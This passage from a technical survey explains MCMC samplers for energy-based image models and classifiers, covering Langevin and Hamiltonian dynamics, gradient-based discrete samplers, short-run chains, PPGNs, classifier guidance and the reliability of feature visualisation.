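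The Hamiltonian method's advantage comes from taking many leapfrog steps between draws of φ. For a small digit classifier, Dai and colleagues used 100 leapfrog steps of size 0.0001 and a mass of 0.0001. Where the energy is nearly flat, each step moves a pixel by about 0.01 in the same direction, so the pixel travels about 1 in total. A hundred Langevin steps of 0.01 would move it only about 0.1, because random steps mostly cancel. But long trajectories are easier to get wrong. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, thought the Hamiltonian method might be more efficient but found Langevin dynamics more stable.

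### DNA letters and tokens

A gradient step from the letter A in a DNA sequence ends somewhere between A and the other letters, which is not a valid sequence. The simplest way to avoid this is Gibbs sampling. It picks one position, computes the score of the sequence with each possible letter there, and draws the new letter from the resulting probabilities while all other positions stay fixed. *Self-Adapting Noise-Contrastive Estimation for Energy-Based Models* (2022) describes it as a special case of Metropolis–Hastings with an acceptance rate of 1, because the proposal already has the right probabilities and all the terms in the acceptance ratio cancel.

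Gibbs sampling is slow. One pass over a DNA sequence of 1,000 letters takes up to 4,000 runs of the network, and updating a single position in a text takes 50,000 runs if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Much of this computation is spent on positions that keep their value. Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, give the example of black-and-white images of handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is in the background or inside a stroke and will almost certainly stay the same, while only pixels at the edge of a stroke are likely to flip.

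Their method, Gibbs-With-Gradients, uses the gradient to find such positions. Write f(x) for log p(x) without the constant log Z. Ideally we would propose each single-position change with probability proportional to exp((f(x′) − f(x))/2). The division by 2 matters. If we divide by some other number τ, the ratio in the acceptance probability contains the factor

exp((1 − 2/τ)(f(x′) − f(x)))

which vanishes only at τ = 2. What remains is the ratio of the two proposals' normalising constants, and this is close to 1 because x and x′ are neighbours. But computing f(x′) for every neighbour takes as many runs of the network as there are neighbours. Gibbs-With-Gradients estimates all the differences from one gradient instead. For bits, flipping position i changes f by approximately −(2xᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂xᵢ. The method draws a position using these estimates, flips it, computes the gradient again for the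 reverse move, and accepts or rejects with the exact values of f. A poor estimate therefore costs efficiency but does not distort the long-run distribution.

In the 100-bit example the estimates are exact. At 73 ones, each of the 27 zeros has a weight of e^½ and each of the 73 ones has a weight of e^−½, so about half the proposals add a one and half remove one. The chain accepts about 99% of them, compared with 54% for the blind version. On real networks the saving can be large. To train energy models of small black-and-white images stably, Grathwohl and Swersky's team needed 800 steps of plain Gibbs sampling per training update, but 40 with the new method. For images with 256 grey levels, they estimated that plain Gibbs sampling would take about 870 times as long.

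Gibbs-With-Gradients still changes only one position per step. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2022), in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions*, change many. They took the bell curve from which Langevin dynamics draws its next input and restricted it to the valid inputs. The formula then splits into a separate factor for each position:

qᵢ(xᵢ′∣x) ∝ exp(½ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) − (xᵢ′ − xᵢ)²/(2a))

where a is a step size. One gradient thus gives the probabilities for every position, and the sampler can redraw all positions in parallel. Letters and tokens need only a change of notation, with a vector for each letter.

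With a = 0.2 in the 100-bit example, a zero flips with probability 0.119 and a one with probability 0.047, so six to seven bits change per step on average when the number of ones is near its typical value. Without an accept/reject step, the chain settles at an average of 71.5 ones instead of the correct 73.1. Zhang and colleagues proved that this bias disappears as a shrinks if f is quadratic, and that it stays small if f is nearly quadratic.

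Neural networks are not always close to quadratic. When Zhang and colleagues trained energy models on small images, leaving out the accept/reject step made little difference for handwritten digits. For Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, it halved the computation per step but lowered the log-likelihood of test images from −91 to −146. They also constructed a case in which gradients are useless. The function f(x) = 2c·sin(πx/2), defined on the two inputs −1 and 1, makes one more probable than the other by an amount that depends on c, but its gradient is zero at both. A DNA model's gradient similarly depends on how the network behaves on inputs between one letter and another, where it has had no training data.

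Changing several positions together helps when they depend on one another. Replacing one word often ruins a sentence that would still work if a second word changed with it. Zhang and colleagues masked a quarter of the words in 20 sentences and sampled replacements from the language model BERT. The parallel sampler, which changes several words at once, gave more varied sentences than Gibbs sampling, with a self-similarity of 72.6 against 86.8, but its overlap with real text was slightly lower, at 21.9 against 23.8. *Score-Repellent Monte Carlo* (2026) treats both gradient methods as a proposal built from the gradient followed by a Metropolis–Hastings correction.

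### When step size and noise come apart

Many papers on image models don't use Langevin dynamics as written above. They choose the gradient coefficient α and the noise σ separately:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α ∇ₓs(xₖ) + σ zₖ

This sampler is usually called SGLD, for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, although in the original method the step size determines the noise and the steps shrink over time. Du and Mordatch give the proper formula in their text, but their algorithm uses a gradient coefficient of 1 and sets the noise separately. For JEM, Grathwohl and colleagues used a gradient coefficient of α = 1 and a noise level of σ = 0.01. Their appendix gives a step size of 2, which the formula halves. They explain that with the proper ratio of step size to noise, the noise overwhelms the gradient at any step size large enough to be useful. They acknowledge that the relaxed version is no longer a valid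 MCMC sampler.

We can still ask which distribution it would sample if we read it as Langevin dynamics. Under a flat reference, ∇ₓ log p(x) is ∇ₓs(x)/T. Matching the noise terms gives ε = σ, and matching the gradient terms gives ε²/(2T) = α. Therefore

T = σ²/(2α) = 0.01²/2 = 1/20,000

An input that scores 0.001 higher than another is 1.001 times as probable at T = 1, and about 485 million (e²⁰) times as probable at T = 1/20,000. Sampling at T = 1 with a gradient coefficient of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 1.41. JEM's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a single step with that much noise would make any picture unrecognizable.

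The figure of 1/20,000 is itself approximate, because Langevin dynamics assumes small steps and a coefficient of 1 is large. Suppose that along some direction the energy is cx²/2, so that c measures how sharply it curves. The long-run variance of the chain is then

(T/c) / (1 − αc/2)

where T/c is the correct value. With α = 1 and c = 0.1 the variance is 5% too large. At c = 1 it is double, which amounts to an effective temperature of 1/10,000, and from c = 2 upwards the updates overshoot and never settle. A single temperature therefore cannot describe the procedure in every direction.

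In practice the procedure is close to optimisation. JEM normally took 20 steps per training update, and over 20 steps the noise moves a pixel by only about 0.045, so nearly all of the change from static to a picture has to come from the gradient. Nijkamp and Hill's team switched the noise off in the models they trained with short chains and still got realistic images.

### Stuck chains and the starting point

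Low temperature also makes mixing worse. Different kinds of pictures occupy separate regions of high probability, and a chain has to pass through inputs with higher energy to move between them. The waiting time for a crossing grows roughly as exp(barrier/T), where the barrier is the extra energy required. For a barrier of 0.001, this factor is 1.001 at T = 1 and 485 million at T = 1/20,000. The second number is only a guide, because large steps may sometimes jump a barrier, but a chain at that temperature will usually stay in the first region it enters.

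When a chain stops before it converges, its output depends on where it started. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues showed this in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model* (2019). They blended two noise images in varying proportions and ran the chain from each blend, and the resulting faces changed smoothly from one person to another. They could also search for a noise image from which the chain would reproduce a real photograph. Neither would work with a converged chain, because its output doesn't depend on its starting point.

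The number of steps also matters. Du and Mordatch stored earlier outputs in a replay buffer and started 95% of their chains from it, with the rest starting from noise. JEM uses the same scheme. Grathwohl and colleagues noticed that on CIFAR-10, short chains almost always produced frogs and long ones cars. If the chains had converged, the proportions of frogs and cars would not depend on how long they had run.

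### Good images from short chains

Inaccurate sampling can still produce good images. Nijkamp and Zhu's team trained an energy network by starting every run from uniform noise, taking a fixed number of Langevin steps, and treating the results as fair samples. They called the outcome "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". With 100 steps, it generated realistic faces. On FID, a standard measure that compares generated and real images using another network's features (lower is better), it scored 23.0 for faces, against 32.7 for DCGAN, a generative adversarial network.

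They argue that the short chain is itself a valid generator. Training stops changing the network when generated and real images match, on average, in the statistics that the network computes. This match holds for images produced by exactly 100 steps, even if their distribution is far from the Gibbs distribution. They therefore keep the 100-step procedure and stop treating the energy as a model of the data.

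The companion study by Nijkamp and Hill's team ran such chains for much longer. The images became oversaturated, and their energy fell far below that of real photographs. The same happened with networks from other groups, including that of Du and Mordatch, who had already reported that many steps give saturated images. The team found no earlier network of this kind whose long-run samples stayed realistic.

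This happens because training can make the network's gradients just strong enough to turn noise into a realistic picture in the allotted number of steps. If the number of steps goes up, the gradients shrink to match. Results from the short-run study are consistent with this. As the number of steps rose from 5 to 100, the average gradient fell from 7.78 to 0.49, and the product of the two stayed between about 38 and 49. Such a network has learned to turn noise into pictures in a set number of steps, and nothing in its training controls what happens to the images if sampling continues past that number.

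Training can produce a better energy, but it takes more computation. Nijkamp and Hill's team kept the noise on, set ε to 0.015, took 500 steps per update and continued 10,000 stored chains instead of starting from noise each time, which would have needed about 20,000 steps per update. The long-run images then stayed realistic. The stored chains still did not move freely between different kinds of image, but the team counted them as approximate samples because their starting points already covered the main regions.

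An ordinary classifier is not trained with a sampler, so its gradients have not adapted to a particular number of steps. If we run 100 sampling steps from noise on one, the output depends on the network, the noise, the step size and the decision to stop at 100. The output can still be an input that the network scores highly, but we learn little from it about how common such inputs are under the Gibbs distribution or which other inputs different runs would have produced.

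### Evidence that outputs are samples

To call the outputs samples, we need evidence that the chain has reached its target distribution. Realistic appearance doesn't count, since short chains have it too. No single check is enough, but these cover different failures:

| Check | Good sign | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept/reject step at a stated temperature | The chain accepts a healthy share of proposals | The chain has not reached some regions |
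| Chains from very different starts | They agree on scores and on the mix of outputs | No start leads to some region |
| Runs many times longer | Scores and appearance do not drift | Moves between regions are very rare |
| Effective sample size | The chain yields many independent draws' worth of information | The chain has explored only one region |
| A test case with a known answer | The sampler reproduces it | The real network is harder |

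Statisticians often compare chains from different starts using R-hat, which measures the variation between chains relative to the variation within each one and approaches 1 when the chains agree. The effective sample size accounts for the similarity between successive outputs. For example, 10,000 steps of a slow chain may carry no more information than 50 independent draws. Both diagnostics depend on the quantity we measure. Two chains can have the same average score even if one produces only frogs and the other only cars, so it makes sense to track several quantities, including the contents of the outputs.

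To check Gibbs-With-Gradients against a known answer, Grathwohl and Swersky's team used a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older kind of network whose structure allows an efficient exact form of Gibbs sampling. Samples from the two methods were as close to each other as two sets of samples from the exact method. The 100-bit string allows a similar check on a smaller scale, because a sampler that doesn't average 73.1 ones at T = 1 has an error.

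For a model trained on data, we can also compare the average energy of its samples with that of real inputs. A large gap means that the training or the sampling has failed, but a small one is weak evidence of success. Nijkamp and Hill's team found that training closes the gap within a few updates even when the chains never converge.

### SGLD against a predictor-corrector sampler

*Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation* (Knopov, August 2026) tested on CIFAR-10 whether a different sampler would improve JEM. Knopov adapted the sampler from diffusion models, where a predictor step moves the image from one noise level to the next and corrector steps apply Langevin dynamics within a level. The length of the predictor step is proportional to the difference between the two levels' noise variances. JEM has only one noise level, so this difference is zero and the predictor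 would not move the image. Knopov replaced it with a gradient step without noise, which alternated with an ordinary SGLD step.

The replacement halves the noise for the same amount of gradient. By the formula above, the experiment compares nominal temperatures of 1/20,000 and 1/40,000, and we would not expect much difference. Knopov points out that the theory behind the original predictor-corrector method does not cover the adapted version.

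Knopov trained two networks with each sampler, using 40 gradient evaluations per update, and compared how well the networks detected five sets of unfamiliar images. The other two tests used a single SGLD-trained network. In one, both samplers generated 10,000 images from noise with 1,000 gradient evaluations each, and Knopov repeated this with three random seeds. In the other, the samplers altered test images for 20 gradient evaluations, and Knopov then used the network's energy to detect unfamiliar images.

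| Test | SGLD | Predictor-corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection after training, average AUROC of each run | 0.6998, 0.7047 | 0.7003, 0.7155 |
| Images generated from noise, FID (lower is better) | 52.89 | 57.76 |
| Detection after altering the images, average AUROC | 0.5701 | 0.5706 |

The first test shows no clear winner. The predictor-corrector's average is 0.0056 higher, but its two runs differ by 0.0152, and the 95% interval for the difference between methods is −0.0046 to 0.0161. The ranking also changed during training, with SGLD ahead after 90 passes through the data and behind after 105. All four runs collapsed after 115 to 132 passes. Knopov estimates that showing the two samplers to be equivalent would take about 12 runs each, or about 680 hours on an A100 processor.

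In the second test, SGLD had the better FID with every seed, by 4.87 points on average. Knopov suggests that SGLD's extra noise may help when a chain starts from nothing, but did not test this. In the third test, the samplers differed by less than 0.007 on every image set, and both did worse than no sampling. For house numbers, the energy of the unaltered image gave an AUROC of 0.568, and 20 steps of SGLD reduced it to 0.500, which is no better than guessing.

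Images in the same network's replay buffer had an FID of 44.46, better than the 52.89 of SGLD samples started from fresh noise. The buffer images came from chains that had started earlier in training and continued as the network changed. If 1,000 steps had been enough for SGLD to converge from noise, and the buffer had also converged, the two sets would have had about the same quality.

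## Drawing images that a chosen unit scores highly

Dai and colleagues trained two classifiers in the ordinary way, LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw images from one unit at a time, with the potential U(x) = −s(x) + |x|²/(2σ²) and σ = 10. This required only the network and the white-noise reference, whereas several earlier methods had to search a large collection of photographs.

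The method also works for units inside the network. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, each of which applies a set of filters at every position in the image. To sample from a filter in the second layer, all the later layers were removed, and the image size was chosen so that each of the layer's 256 filters gave a single response. The chosen filter's response was the score.

| Setting | LeNet, output units | AlexNet, filters | AlexNet, output units |
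|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 300 | 100 | 500 |
| Leapfrog steps per iteration | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Step size | 0.0001 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| Mass | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Minutes per sample | 0.4 | 0.5 (first layer) | 12 |

They printed samples for digits, filters in all five layers and object categories such as starfish, and called them "meaningful and varied". They judged this by eye, and did not test whether viewers could name the objects, measure the variety, or report acceptance rates or comparisons between chains.

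We can estimate how far the chains could have moved from their settings. In a direction that the network ignores, each AlexNet iteration moves a pixel by about 0.047 in a random direction, so 500 iterations move it by about 1.1. The reference distribution has a standard deviation of 10. The chains for AlexNet's output units started from an image of zeros, and removing most of its influence would have taken roughly 90,000 iterations, or a day and a half per sample at the reported speed, so these images are short-run outputs. The LeNet chains moved a pixel by about 1 per iteration and started from noise with the same spread as the reference, so they were much more likely to give fair samples.

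### One best image or many samples

Activation maximisation starts from the same unit but simply climbs to a high score:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α ∇ₓs(xₖ)

A unit with a linear score, s(x) = w·x, shows how activation maximisation differs from sampling. Completing the square in U gives a Gaussian centred on the image σ²w, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Dividing U by a temperature T keeps the same centre but changes the standard deviation to σ√T. At T = 0 only σ²w remains. Activation maximisation returns the same image if each step shrinks the image slightly, as many versions do.

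At T = 1 the noise can easily hide the pattern. For a linear score on a 224-by-224 colour image, the pattern σ²w is as long a vector as the noise only if adding it raises the score by about 150,000, the number of pixel values. If it raises the score by 100, it is about 2.6% as long. Real networks are not linear, but white noise still allows a lot of detail unrelated to the unit.

Activation maximisation often produces similar images from different random starts (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*). *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) shows this for the unit for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. The optimiser kept producing close-ups of a single plant against a green background. These resembled the nine training photographs that activated the unit most, but randomly chosen photographs of cardoons varied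 much more. Someone who saw only the optimised images would get a narrow idea of what the unit responds to.

A high logit also doesn't guarantee that the classifier assigns the image to that class. Maximising the logit for "hartebeest" can raise the one for "impala", a similar antelope, even higher. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested a standard method that builds the image from waves of different frequencies and maximises a class logit. ResNet-50, which supplied the logits, assigned only 21.3% of the resulting images to the intended class.

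The gradient of the log softmax probability is more selective:

∇ log p(y∣x) = ∇s_y(x) − Σₖ p(k∣x) ∇sₖ(x)

The gradient of log p(y∣x) subtracts the average gradient of all the logits, which removes features that raise every class equally, along with any arbitrary function that training added to all the logits. Earlier researchers tried the gradient of p(y∣x), but it worked badly. That gradient has an extra factor of p(y∣x), which is about 0.001 when a 1,000-class network initially gives every class roughly the same probability, so the image hardly changes.

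### Adding a model of natural images

A search for a high score alone usually ends in high-frequency patterns that people can't recognise. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows one that AlexNet labels "bell pepper". Adversarially trained classifiers largely avoid this problem, but for ordinary classifiers researchers added a preference for natural-looking images. Early versions penalised extreme pixel values, blurred the image between steps, or shifted and rotated it at random. These methods corrected the colours and textures, but the overall layout often remained wrong, with pieces of pepper scattered over the picture.

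Plug and Play Generative Networks, or PPGNs, replace these devices with a learned model of images. Nguyen and colleagues started from the product p(x)p(y∣x), where p(x) models images in general and p(y∣x) comes from the classifier. Their update is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ε₁ ∇ log p(xₖ) + ε₂ ∇ log p(y∣xₖ) + ε₃ zₖ

The ε₁ term moves the picture towards a generic realistic image, the ε₂ term towards the chosen class, and the ε₃ term adds Gaussian noise. For small steps, matching this to Langevin dynamics gives the nominal target

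p(x)^(2ε₁/ε₃²) · p(y∣x)^(2ε₂/ε₃²)

The ratio of ε₁ to ε₂ sets how much realism counts against class, and the noise sets the temperature of both. Setting each weight to zero shows what it contributes:

| Weight set to zero | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ε₁ (image model) | Class and noise | Unrecognisable images when working with pixels; with an image generator, a chain stuck on one picture |
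| ε₂ (class) | Image model and noise | Generic images of any class |
| ε₃ (noise) | A search for a peak | Variety only from different starting points |

The entry for ε₂ comes from the formula because the team did not test a weight of exactly zero. They tested a very large ε₁, which outweighed the class term, and the chain drifted from one kind of generic image to another.

The image model itself is a denoising autoencoder, a network R trained to remove Gaussian noise from pictures. Its correction gives the missing gradient:

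∇ log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in its training. The approximation becomes exact as σ goes to zero, given enough capacity and training. When the team applied this to pixels, the images grew blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. They chose the class weight by hand and matched the other two weights to the noise in the autoencoder's training. With those values the nominal target is p(x) squared times p(y∣x) to the power of 305, a long way from the product they started with.

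### Sampling in a generator's code space

Changing pixels one by one is a slow way to turn one realistic picture into another. A generator network G makes this easier by converting a short list of numbers, called a code h, into an image. The PPGN generator takes 4,096 numbers and learned to reconstruct photographs from AlexNet's internal features. A small change to the code can alter a whole object, and most codes produce something that resembles a photograph. The sampler changes h instead of individual pixels, and computes the class gradient by backpropagating through the classifier and the generator.

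A generator alone did not give enough variety, as the cardoons show. The best PPGN added an image-model term for the codes, with weights ε₁ = 10⁻⁵, ε₂ = 1 and ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷. The chain then moved from one picture of a class to another. But the noise is so small that double-precision arithmetic rounds it away when a code value is near 10, which is about the average feature value in AlexNet. The nominal temperature of the class term is 5 × 10⁻³⁵. Nguyen and colleagues say that a proper sampling procedure needs noise, but that a minuscule amount gave better and more varied images. They also acknowledge that this version's image-model term does not come from a true denoising autoencoder. The chain keeps moving without effective noise, so something other than random sampling must be moving it. The formula p(x)p(y∣x) motivates the method but doesn't describe the distribution of the outputs.

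The images were good for 2016, though well short of real photographs. A separate classifier, Inception, recognised the intended class in 59.6% of them and in 76.1% of photographs. In 829 of the 1,000 classes, the generated images were more varied than the photographs in the least varied class.

Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, provide a case in which sampling codes has a precise target. A GAN trains a generator together with a discriminator, a classifier that separates real images from generated ones. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, observed that the best possible discriminator would report that an image is real with probability

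D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

Its logit d(x) is then log[p_data(x)/p_gen(x)], and rearranging gives

p_data(x) = p_gen(x) · exp(d(x))

This is a Gibbs distribution with the generator's output as the reference, the discriminator's logit as the score, and T = 1. The discriminator's training fixes the scale of its logit, so the temperature isn't arbitrary.

We can't evaluate p_gen(x) for most generators, but sampling codes avoids the need to. Suppose that codes z normally come from a simple distribution π(z). Draw a code, generate the image, and keep it with probability proportional to exp(d(G(z))). The kept images follow p_gen(x)exp(d(x)) up to a constant, and the kept codes follow π(z)exp(d(G(z))). So a sampler can work with the energy

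E(z) = −log π(z) − d(G(z))

and convert the final code into an image. The same argument holds for any other score in place of d, including a classifier's logit.

Che and colleagues applied up to 1,000 Langevin steps to the codes of GANs that others had trained. They paired a starting step size of 0.01 with noise of standard deviation 0.1, which is the correct ratio for T = 1 under their formula. SN-GAN, their main test case, improved on both image collections. A higher Inception score is better, because it means that a classifier finds the images more recognisable and varied.

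| Test | Generator alone | With the discriminator's logit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception score | 8.22 | 9.09 |
| CIFAR-10, FID (lower is better) | 21.7 | 15.42 |
| ImageNet, Inception score | 36.8 | 40.2 |
| 25 clusters of points, share of samples near a cluster | 70% | 98% |

The CIFAR-10 figures include some extra training to calibrate the discriminator, but without it the Inception score was still 9.05 and the FID 15.76. The method can't produce kinds of images that the generator never produces. If G never produces a truck, p_gen is zero for trucks, and no finite logit can make them appear. Adding a little noise to the generator's output helps only with images that are already close to realistic ones.

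### Classifier guidance

Diffusion models also supply an image-model gradient. At each noise level t, the model estimates the log-density gradient of noisy images. Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol introduced in 2021, adds the gradient from a classifier trained on noisy images. As *The Uncanny Valley* (2024) describes it, each step draws from a Gaussian whose mean has shifted by the scaled classifier gradient. The combined direction is

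∇ log p_t(x_t) + w ∇ log p(y∣x_t)

which has the same two gradients as a PPGN, with w setting the weight on the class.

With perfect networks and very small steps, guidance with w = 1 produces images that follow p(x)p(y∣x)^w. For other values of w it generally doesn't, because adding noise and raising to a power do not commute. To end with the right distribution, the sampler should weight a noisy image by the average of p(y∣x)^w over all the clean images it might have come from. Guidance instead averages p(y∣x) over those images and raises the result to the power w.

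Suppose one noisy image could come only from clean images that the classifier gives a 50% chance of being a starfish. Another is equally likely to come from an image the classifier is certain is a starfish or from one it is certain is not. The classifier gives both noisy images a probability of 0.5, and guidance with w = 2 squares this to give both a weight of 0.25. That is correct for the first, but the second should have a weight of 0.5, because half of its possible clean images have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0. Guidance therefore gives too little weight to noisy images that could still become very good examples.

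Smaller steps would not remove this error. Running enough Langevin steps at the last, almost noiseless level would remove it, but the chain would then have to mix among finished images, which is the difficulty diffusion models normally avoid. Errors in the classifier's estimates for noisy images add to the problem.

### Features from the network and features from the prior

An image may look realistic only because of the image model used to draw it. Pictures for "bell pepper" contain shiny green fragments when drawn without such a model and whole peppers when drawn with one. The picture alone can't show whether the classifier has learned the shape of a pepper or responds just to shiny green skin, with the image model adding the rest. Görgün and colleagues call this ambiguity a key drawback of learned image models.

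We can separate the contributions of the image model and the classifier by changing one and keeping the other fixed. Features that appear just as often when the class weight is zero come from the image model, while those that change when we swap the classifier come from the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues describe a test of this kind in their 2019 survey. They trained AlexNet on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the visualisations took on the wrong colours even though the generator had learned from normal photographs. They also found that the generator could draw blurry and cut-up images, so it does not make everything look normal.

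Real photographs can confirm what a generated image suggests. The survey describes a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches but no birds. When the researchers erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The synthetic images had led to a specific and correct prediction about a photograph, which is much better evidence than their appearance.

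Sampling can also reveal unexpected responses. For an AlexNet filter that others had identified as a face detector, the PPGN produced human faces, dog faces and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. Nguyen and colleagues kept only images on which the filter accounted for at least 97% of the softmax over the filters at that position, then picked 400 of them at random. The houses show that the filter can respond to more than faces, but because the images were selected this way, the frequency of houses is little guide to how often it does so.

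More powerful generators can reach higher scores. *DiG-IN* (2023) adjusts images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, until they activate a neuron more strongly than any training photograph does. This helps with highly specialised neurons, which ordinary text prompts often fail to activate. The result is again an optimised image, so it doesn't show how varied the inputs that activate the neuron are.

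### Can visualisations be trusted?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose visualisations have nothing to do with how they treat photographs. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for synthetic ones, and connected the units roughly as follows, with a very large constant k:

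A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

On a photograph, E = 1 switches off the first term, so A responds to feathers. On an image that starts as noise, E = 0 switches off the second term, and the optimiser produces an image of a donut. Such circuits throughout the last layer of Inception-V1 could make optimising for one unit produce another unit's picture or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

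A second attack added a filter to each unit that is inactive unless the unit's response exceeds any that natural images produce. Optimised images usually produce far larger responses. With the filters added, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave almost identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy did not change.

The visualisations remain accurate under these attacks, since unit A does respond to synthetic donuts. The attacks work because the search takes place among images unlike photographs, which is a problem with the reference distribution. Under a white-noise reference, E marks nearly all inputs as synthetic. Under a reference of real photographs, samples from A would show feathers. A learned image model should help to the extent that its pictures pass as natural, but it introduces the ambiguity about what the model adds. Sampling at a moderate temperature might also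 keep the scores low enough that the silent filters stay inactive, but Geirhos's team tested only optimised images.

Their next experiment used an unmodified network, Inception-V1. They passed visualisations of its output units back through the network and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored around 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, which means that a picture optimised for "cat" produced activations no closer to those of cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza did. Similarity rose only in the last third of the layers.

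They also proved that the best and worst inputs reveal very little about a function in general. Suppose we know a unit's highest and lowest scoring images and both scores. For any other image, we can guess the midpoint of the two scores and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network always exists with the same two extremes and very different scores elsewhere. We can't even reliably tell whether another image's score is closer to the highest or the lowest.

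The theorem doesn't apply to a complete Gibbs distribution, which determines the score up to a constant wherever the reference is positive:

s(x) = T log[p(x)/p₀(x)] + constant

But nobody ever has the complete distribution. A few hundred samples, nearly all from high-scoring regions, leave most of the function open too.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and advise against relying on them to audit someone else's network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, cites experiments by Zimmermann and others in which visualisations gave people no better insight into a network's behaviour than ordinary data samples did. Ordinary samples are not fully reliable either, since *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) manipulates both the synthetic images and the real photographs that supposedly characterise a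 unit.

The most direct reply, *Feature Accentuation* (2024), starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise. It maximises

s(x) − λ ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where h(x) is the activation of an early layer and λ sets how closely the new image must follow the photograph. The resulting images pass the similarity test, and even resemble photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resemble one another. This is less surprising than it sounds, since the method begins with a real image and penalises departures from its activations. Geirhos's team had stressed that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient.

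The method can mislead. Applied to a photograph of an iguana and the logit for "school bus", it adds bus-like features to the animal, although the iguana strongly inhibits that logit. The paper's remedy is to show changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph contributed to the score. Participants in a test had to pick which of two images would activate a unit strongly. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the unit's top photographs and 58.4% with accentuated images. The paper reports a statistically significant benefit, but the advantage over plain photographs is only 2.5 points, and the standard errors are about five points.

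### Large vision models

Much of the recent work concerns vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process each patch as a token. Their inner layers have no convolutional filters to visualise, so *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) treats each dimension of the hidden layers as the counterpart of a filter, combines its activations over all the tokens, and optimises the image for 1,000 steps. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies a method called MACO to the logits and inner layers of transformers. MACO sets the strength of each frequency in the image to its typical value in photographs and optimises only the phase.

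These methods run on large models, but people may not be able to recognize what the resulting images show. Görgün and colleagues generated images for ImageNet classes from several networks and used CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text, to identify the class of each image. The table gives the percentage CLIP identified correctly. "Fourier" is the standard frequency-based method.

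| Network | Real photographs | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 69.1 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 63.5 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 64.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 65.8 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.0 |

The paper's own method, VITAL, also did best in a study with 58 people, who rated the images and described them in their own words. VITAL takes real photographs of the class, records the distribution of activations in each channel, and adjusts a new image until its activations have the same distributions, instead of using activation maximisation. For inner units, it also weights each activation by its relevance to the unit.

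VITAL resembles the texture modelling of the 1990s, which matched histograms of filter responses, but it optimises one image at a time instead of sampling from the maximum-entropy distribution. Its target comes from real photographs of the class, so CLIP's success in naming the class is weak evidence about what the logit alone would favour. VITAL's images are better evidence of which properties of those photographs the network's activations preserve.

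## Training a classifier and its input distribution together

Grathwohl and colleagues ran a test known as "distal adversarials" on three networks. They started from an image of random noise and followed the gradient that raises a classifier's probability for "car" until that probability passed 90%. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the result still looked like noise. An adversarially trained classifier gave images with some structure, but they looked nothing like photographs. JEM produced images with recognisable parts of cars.

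They ran the test for one class and judged the images by eye. It also suits JEM, whose training, unlike ordinary training, repeatedly generates images from noise by following gradients and then corrects the network based on the results.

### Lowering the energy of data and raising that of samples

To learn a distribution over inputs, we adjust the network's weights so that the training images become more probable. For one image,

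−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

The partition function also depends on the weights, because changing them changes the energy of every possible image. Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

∇ log Z = −(1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x′)) ∇E(x′) dx′

The right-hand side is minus the average of ∇E over the model's own distribution. Writing that average with angle brackets, we get

∇[−log p(x)] = ∇E(x) − ⟨∇E(x′)⟩

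An average over samples replaces the partition function. Each update lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images the model generates. When the model's distribution matches the data, these two changes cancel on average.

In the earlier example with three inputs, input B had logits (5, 3) and 91% of the marginal probability. Suppose the three inputs are equally common in the data and we can adjust each energy separately. The gradient for each energy is the input's frequency in the data minus its probability under the model, which is 0.333 − 0.909 = −0.576 for B and +0.288 for A and C. Gradient descent raises B's energy and lowers the other two until each input has a probability of one third. Cross-entropy cannot make this correction because adding the same constant to both of B's logits leaves its label probabilities unchanged. The new term determines this constant for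 every input, up to a shift shared by all inputs.

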